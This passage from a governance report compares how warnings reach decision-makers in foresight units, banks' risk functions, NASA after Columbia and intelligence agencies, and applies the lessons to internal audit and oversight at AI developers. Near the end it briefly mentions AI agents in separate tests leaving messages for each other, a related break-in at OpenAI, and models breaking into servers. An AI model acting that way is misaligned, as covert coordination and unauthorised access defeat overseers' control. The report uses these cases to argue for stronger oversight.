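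Acting on all 22 lessons would still have left large gaps. Cygnus dealt only with influenza and did not let participants practise stopping the spread of a virus. Exercise Alice, in the same year, covered rare and dangerous infections, but nobody at the health department considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. In February 2017, the ministers on the subcommittee asked officials to consider more radical ways to control transmission, and discussed whether people outside essential services should stay at home. The board left both out of its work plan. Completing every item on the plan would not have created a system for mass testing or quarantine.

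Many of the people who would have to respond also knew little about the lessons of Cygnus. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, which plan for emergencies, took part. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, got the report only in 2020, after another organisation had gone to court. If officials had published it in 2017, councils and care homes could have asked what the government was doing about the weaknesses.

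The Inquiry recommended an exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge the planning. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that governments would publish their findings within three months and an action plan within six. Publication would help, but the deadlines are for writing plans, not carrying them out. The readiness board had an outline work plan by April 2017, about six months after Cygnus, so it would have roughly met the second deadline and still failed in the same way. Setting a date for completing the work on each lesson, and naming an official who must explain any delay in public, would address the problem more directly.

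### What the comparative studies rest on

Britain's Government Office for Science commissioned the 2021 review from the School of International Futures to find out what makes foresight useful. The review covers Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. It recommends a mix of central units and staff in departments, regular reports that many officials help to produce, training, and leaders who support the work.

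It found that units close to the centre of power tended to have more influence, but other departments often thought these units were out of touch with the daily pressures of making policy. In every country it covered, the central unit needed somebody to connect it to the people who wrote policy. In Singapore, this was a powerful champion. In Canada, it was the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and sits on the steering committee of Policy Horizons, the national foresight unit. It seems plausible that AI developers need a similar connection, since testers who understand a model may not know which executive can change the launch plan.

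The evidence for these findings is mostly what people said. The researchers read the literature, interviewed practitioners, held a workshop with more than 30 experts and drew on their own experience. Foresight practitioners know a lot about how their units work, but they have an interest in believing that the work matters. So does the School of International Futures, which advises governments on foresight. It also chose countries partly because their foresight already seemed active and influential, so the study can't establish that unsuccessful units lack the same features.

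According to the review, it is much harder to connect a piece of foresight with a particular change in policy than to find officials who value foresight. Governments therefore use substitutes, such as how many requests a unit receives. Policy Horizons counts its continued existence as a sign of influence, along with feedback and demand. A unit that told ministers only what they wanted to hear might do well on all three. Survival is also a poor measure of usefulness, because Britain's readiness board existed for three years and left most of the Cygnus lessons unfinished.

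Other comparisons have similar limits. The OECD's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021) collects examples of successful arrangements, which can give governments ideas, but it doesn't test whether they produce better decisions. For its work with Portugal's planning centre, the OECD (2023) arranged meetings with foresight units in Spain, Lithuania, Belgium, Finland and Germany. Ross Dawson's *Government foresight programs*, a consultant's survey, covers 79 bodies in 52 countries and notes that units in the executive reach decision-makers but can be closed by an administrative order. That fits what happened in Washington, but it doesn't show how often such units are right.

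The School of International Futures also cites research that followed companies over time and linked mature foresight to better financial performance, which is at least a measured outcome. But a well-run company is likely to have both good foresight and good profits, and profit may not reflect whether anyone prevented a disaster.

A better test would record each warning and who received it when a unit gives it, and later record what they did and whether the danger appeared. Singapore's list of issues that led to action and issues that were deferred is a start, though it doesn't include false alarms. Governments would have to wait decades to judge many of their warnings, but an AI developer could often check its staff's forecasts of new abilities within a year or two.

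## Evidence on reporting lines from banking, spaceflight and intelligence

No study has followed a large number of warnings to see what happens to them under different reporting lines. Banking provides the closest substitute. Many banks have a chief risk officer, who monitors the risks that colleagues take for profit, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested all these banks at once. In spaceflight, investigators examined one failure in detail, and NASA then changed who could object to a launch. Scholars of intelligence have studied why leaders act on some warnings and ignore others.

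### Risk officers who report to the board

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined how 372 American banks organised their risk management in 2006 and how they then performed. An investor who held shares in the average bank from the start of July 2007 to the end of 2008 lost 38%.

The researchers had data on the chief risk officer's reporting line for only 85 banks, which were larger on average than the rest. The officer reported directly to the board of directors at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had a different reporting line or no chief risk officer.

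The table gives the estimated effect of each feature in percentage points, after allowing for differences such as a bank's size, capital and loans.

| Feature of the bank in 2006 | Share return, July 2007 to December 2008 | Return on equity, 2007 and 2008 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk officer reports to the board | +24.1 | +9.5 |
| Risk officer reports to the chief executive | −27.8 | −16.6 |
| Has a risk committee | −30.7 | −24.4 |
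| Each yearly meeting of that committee | +4.8 | +4.6 |

The gap in share returns between the two reporting lines is therefore about 52 percentage points, which is very large but also very uncertain. The published figures imply a 95% range of roughly 7 to 41 points for the advantage of reporting to the board, and the range for the chief executive's group almost reaches zero. In a group of seven banks, one that lost an extra 70 points would lower the average by 10.

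Having the risk officer on the bank's executive board made no significant difference. A risk committee seemed to help only if it met often. In the share-return estimates, banks with a committee did better than banks without one only if the committee met more than six times a year, and the average committee met about four times. A committee that seldom meets may even do harm if others assume it is dealing with the problem, as Britain's health secretary did with the pandemic board.

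The main weakness of the study is that cautious banks may choose strong risk officers. Directors who worry about losses are more likely to ask the risk officer to report to them and to turn down a risky investment. The reporting line could then reflect their caution and have no effect of its own.

Aebi and colleagues dealt with part of this problem. They measured governance before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused the reporting lines. They also controlled for each bank's performance in the 1998 crisis, when a cautious bank should also have done well, and the results hardly changed. But they acknowledged that they had no valid instrument, meaning something that affects a bank's reporting line but has no other connection with its losses. Without one, they could not rule out that some other difference between the banks explained the losses.

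Share prices are also an indirect measure of whether anyone listened to a warning. The researchers thought a powerful risk officer might cost shareholders money in normal years by stopping risks that would have paid off. A company that judges the officer by those years will probably conclude that the job is unnecessary.

### How much the risk officer counts

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied fewer banks over a longer period. Their 72 listed companies held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index of the strength of risk management from six facts:

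- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

The index combines the six features using a statistical method that gives more weight to those that tend to occur together. It measures the officer's standing and the board's attention, which a reporting line is supposed to provide. It does not include whom the officer reported to.

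The researchers compared the index with tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. When the index was one standard deviation higher, tail risk the following year was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the method, which means an average fall of about 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. This effect is much smaller than the one Aebi and colleagues found, and we find it easier to believe.

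Ellul and Yerramilli took the problem of cautious banks seriously, and some of their evidence suggests that it is real. The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next eleven years and did not strengthen it any faster. Some banks apparently have a lasting taste for risk that affects both what they buy and whom they hire to manage risk.

They therefore also compared each bank with itself in different years, which removes the effect of any trait that stays the same. The 13.2% figure comes from this comparison. But a bank's attitude to risk can change, for example when a new chief executive both sells risky assets and promotes the risk officer. To allow for this, the researchers used as an instrument how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. Competitors do not choose a bank's investments,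 so their changes should affect its later risk only through its own risk management. Stronger risk management was still linked to lower tail risk.

The instrument is ingenious but imperfect, because banks of similar size face similar regulators and markets, which could affect their risk in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli thought that strong officers reduce risk, that cautious banks also choose strong officers, and that the two effects are very hard to separate. They also tested the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither was significantly linked to tail risk, so the study doesn't show which part of the arrangement a company should copy.

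### What happened when the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 came closer to an experiment because it forced some banks to make appointments they had not made voluntarily. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. The officer had to report directly to both the chief executive and the committee.

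Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that the law had forced to change with banks that already complied. They also compared banks just above a size threshold with banks just below it, which should be similar in most other ways. Risk fell after the law passed, but it did not fall further at the banks that had to appoint new officers. Comparing risk only before and after the law would have made those officers seem responsible for the drop.

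The researchers later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that the required committee or officer significantly reduced risk in 3% of the versions, which is about what chance could produce. It significantly increased risk in 14% and had no significant effect in the other 83%. The evidence is weaker for officers than for committees, because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for the researchers to compare those on either side of it.

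This result is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's. A bank that wants a strong risk officer can pay that person well and listen to them, but one that only wants to obey the law can appoint somebody the traders ignore. Regulators can check whether the post exists much more easily than whether anyone listens to the person in it. AI developers could likewise fill the monitoring and assurance roles in the European Code of Practice with people who are ignored.

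Appointing a risk officer may even encourage risk-taking. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) points out that banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply after many of them appointed chief risk officers. One suggested reason is that these officers wanted the best return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives seemed to offer it. Another is "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances. Similarly, an AI developer's executives could treat having a safety team as a reason to train a riskier model.

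### Safety staff whom the shuttle programme paid

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during the launch 16 days earlier. Engineers knew about the impact and wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but the flight's managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had hit shuttles many times without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat the damage as something to repair after landing. In effect, the engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get pictures that might have provided the evidence.

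The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) blames NASA's culture as much as the foam that struck the shuttle. Managers were under intense pressure to deliver part of the International Space Station by a fixed date. The Board also saw similarities to the loss of Challenger in 1986. Before that launch, NASA had asked a contractor to prove that it was unsafe to fly, when it should have required proof that it was safe.

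After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

The shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety work, so a programme manager who was short of money could save some by cutting safety checks. The programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. Staff who depend on a manager for funding may also find it hard to keep telling that manager to stop. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had stayed silent while the programme kept accepting foam strikes without a sufficient engineering reason.

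NASA therefore already had a safety organisation and engineers who had noticed the danger, but no one outside the programme had the right to insist on an answer. Similarly, when OpenAI's employees sent emails about poor monitoring of tests, the people who received the warning also wanted the models released on time.

### What NASA's independent authority changed

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers (permissions to fly despite an unmet requirement). Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal quoted Board member Stephen Turcotte as saying that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins".

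Under this arrangement, managers who wanted to fly despite repeated foam strikes would have needed a waiver from an engineer who was not responsible for the launch date. For each request, somebody would also have had to write down why the risk was acceptable. The Board had seen a similar separation work in the US Navy's submarine safety programme.

NASA's chief engineer first gave this authority to individual experts called warrant holders. Three covered parts of the shuttle system, one covered the space station, and others covered engineering disciplines across NASA. They were funded from a central pool and could not report to a programme manager. On human safety, a warrant holder had the same authority as the manager, and either could take a disagreement to headquarters. The warrant holders also had networks of trusted engineers around the agency who brought them information, so they did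 not have to wait for the programme to report a problem.

This version lasted about a year. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, moved the authority into the existing engineering departments but kept it outside the programme manager's chain of command. Before a flight, engineers certified that the requirements were safe, the programme manager certified that the shuttle met them, and safety staff checked that the manager was right. Engineers who work on the hardware every day are probably quicker to notice a fault than a separate group of experts. But the change came just as the shuttle was returning to regular flights, when independent objections would be most inconvenient.

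Harold Gehman, who chaired the Board, had worried about this. He told Congress that NASA should not have to rely on managers stepping in at the last moment once "cost and schedule pressures have resumed", according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. In observations written before the first new launch and published by SpaceRef, some members of the group overseeing the return to flight described repeated problems with NASA's rigour, its handling of risk and requirements, and its leadership.

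In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, and they did not appeal. The crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery flew safely in July.

The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since most risky launches succeed. But the objection had reached the person with the power to decide, and everyone knew who had accepted the risk and why. In 2003 the engineers' concerns had not reached that level. The reform therefore seems to have improved escalation, but the final decision stayed with an administrator who also wanted the shuttle to fly.

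### Why leaders disregard intelligence warnings

Griffin had heard the objection and decided to go ahead. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that in famous intelligence failures, too, it is most often the leaders receiving the analysis who make the worst mistakes. He thought that analysts make them only occasionally, and that the people who collect information seldom do. The leaders are busy, the evidence is ambiguous, and they have already committed themselves to a policy that depends on certain beliefs.

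Betts was sceptical of reorganisation because each remedy has a drawback. If analysts report weaker signs of danger, they will raise more false alarms, and leaders will stop listening. If a leader appoints someone to argue against every plan, colleagues soon learn to treat the objections as a ritual. Betts concluded that reforms could help a little but that some failures were inevitable. His argument is a warning against expecting a new reporting line to solve the problem, though even a small improvement may be valuable when the possible loss is very large.

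Erik Dahl is more hopeful. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared failures such as Pearl Harbor with successes such as the Battle of Midway, and terrorist attacks with plots the authorities stopped. General warnings were common before the failures and seldom led to action. Prevention usually required a precise warning about a particular attack and a leader ready to believe it.

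In 1942, American codebreakers knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF". To check that AF was Midway, they had the island report by radio that its water plant had broken down, and soon intercepted a Japanese message that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who already trusted his intelligence officers, sent his aircraft carriers to wait for the Japanese fleet.

Dahl's cases can't show how many equally precise warnings turned out to be wrong. Precise warnings also tend to come late. An executive can easily dismiss a forecast that models will be dangerous hackers within a year, even though it leaves time to prepare. A record of a model breaking into a particular server is hard to dismiss, but it exists only once the model has the ability. A developer could reduce this problem by attaching obligations to forecasts in advance, as OpenAI did in 2023, so that staff don't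 have to persuade executives each time.

In *Recasting the Warning–Response Problem* (2010), a paper on preventing armed conflict, Christoph Meyer and colleagues treat warning as a form of persuasion. On this view, a warning's success depends on who gives it, what it says, and what the recipient already believes and wants. Besides stating the danger, analysts need to know which decision the recipient faces and what could still be done.

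This complicates the case for independence, because embedded testers may have earned the trust of the people training a model, while a distant reviewer can be right but fail to persuade anyone. But a warning shouldn't depend entirely on the charm or reputation of the person giving it, and formal rights matter most to staff who are right but unpopular.

### Three lines of defence in an AI developer

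In *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed that AI developers adopt an arrangement common in banks and other large companies. Researchers and product managers are responsible for the risks, risk and compliance specialists advise them and check their work, and internal auditors report to the board on whether the whole system works. The European Code later divided the work in much the same way.

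Schuett expects this to expose risks that nobody covers, make existing safeguards more effective and help directors oversee executives. For example, a company that wrote down who held each role would probably have noticed that nobody was looking for untracked abilities. But each group may rely on the others. Many banks had all three lines before 2008, and traders could still assume that the risk department would stop anything truly dangerous.

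In a later article, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argues for the auditors in particular. Dangerous abilities can appear unnoticed, and directors hear about them mainly from the executives they are supposed to supervise. Auditors could give the board a second account and also receive reports from whistleblowers. They could ask when staff last tested whether a model can design a pathogen, who saw the result and what that person did, without having to judge the model's ability themselves.

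Auditors could also test the reporting line by asking an engineer to report an invented but realistic problem, such as agents in separate tests leaving messages for each other, and timing how long the report takes to reach someone with the power to stop the tests. At OpenAI in the spring of 2026, such a drill might have revealed the gap between the team that saw the message board and the staff who later handled the break-in.

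The obvious objections are cost and delay. The cost should be manageable, because ten auditors in a company of 5,000 people would be 0.2% of the staff. Delay would be a more serious concern if auditors had to approve every release, but Schuett's auditors examine the process and need not hold up a launch, much as financial auditors do not approve each payment. The drawback is that they may find a fault only after it has affected several models.

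Expertise is harder to provide. An auditor trained in accounting may accept a weak test because the paperwork is complete. People who can recognise a weak test are scarce and usually prefer to build models. A developer could lend its auditors a few testers for a year at a time, but testers who will soon return to a research manager have a reason to go easy on that manager. Outside specialists avoid this problem, and OpenAI already has four organisations assessing its work from inside the company. Schuett also acknowledges that senior managers can capture an audit team. The board can make this less likely by hiring the chief auditor, setting the audit budget and meeting the auditor without executives present.

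### What outside ratings measure

Several organisations now rate how AI developers manage risk. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores developers' published frameworks on criteria that include who makes decisions, who may challenge them, and whether the company has audits and board oversight. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts grade companies in several areas, including governance and accountability, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey.

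These ratings make it easier to compare companies and see which have left a role unassigned, but they depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. A developer can raise its score by describing an audit team in detail, even if the auditors have never changed a decision, and a developer with good procedures it hasn't disclosed may score badly.

Ellul and Yerramilli's index also came mostly from public filings, and it still predicted which banks would have fewer very bad days. Ratings of AI developers might prove as useful, but nobody can test this properly yet. There are only a handful of leading developers, compared with the 72 banks in the index, and the public often learns of an incident because the company disclosed it. A developer that discloses its incidents could therefore appear to have more of them than a secretive one with the same record.

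Raters could get better evidence by asking each developer for a dated record of warnings, including how long each one took to reach someone who could stop the work. The same kind of record would help to judge foresight units. Companies might refuse or choose flattering examples, so an auditor who reports to the board should check the answers.
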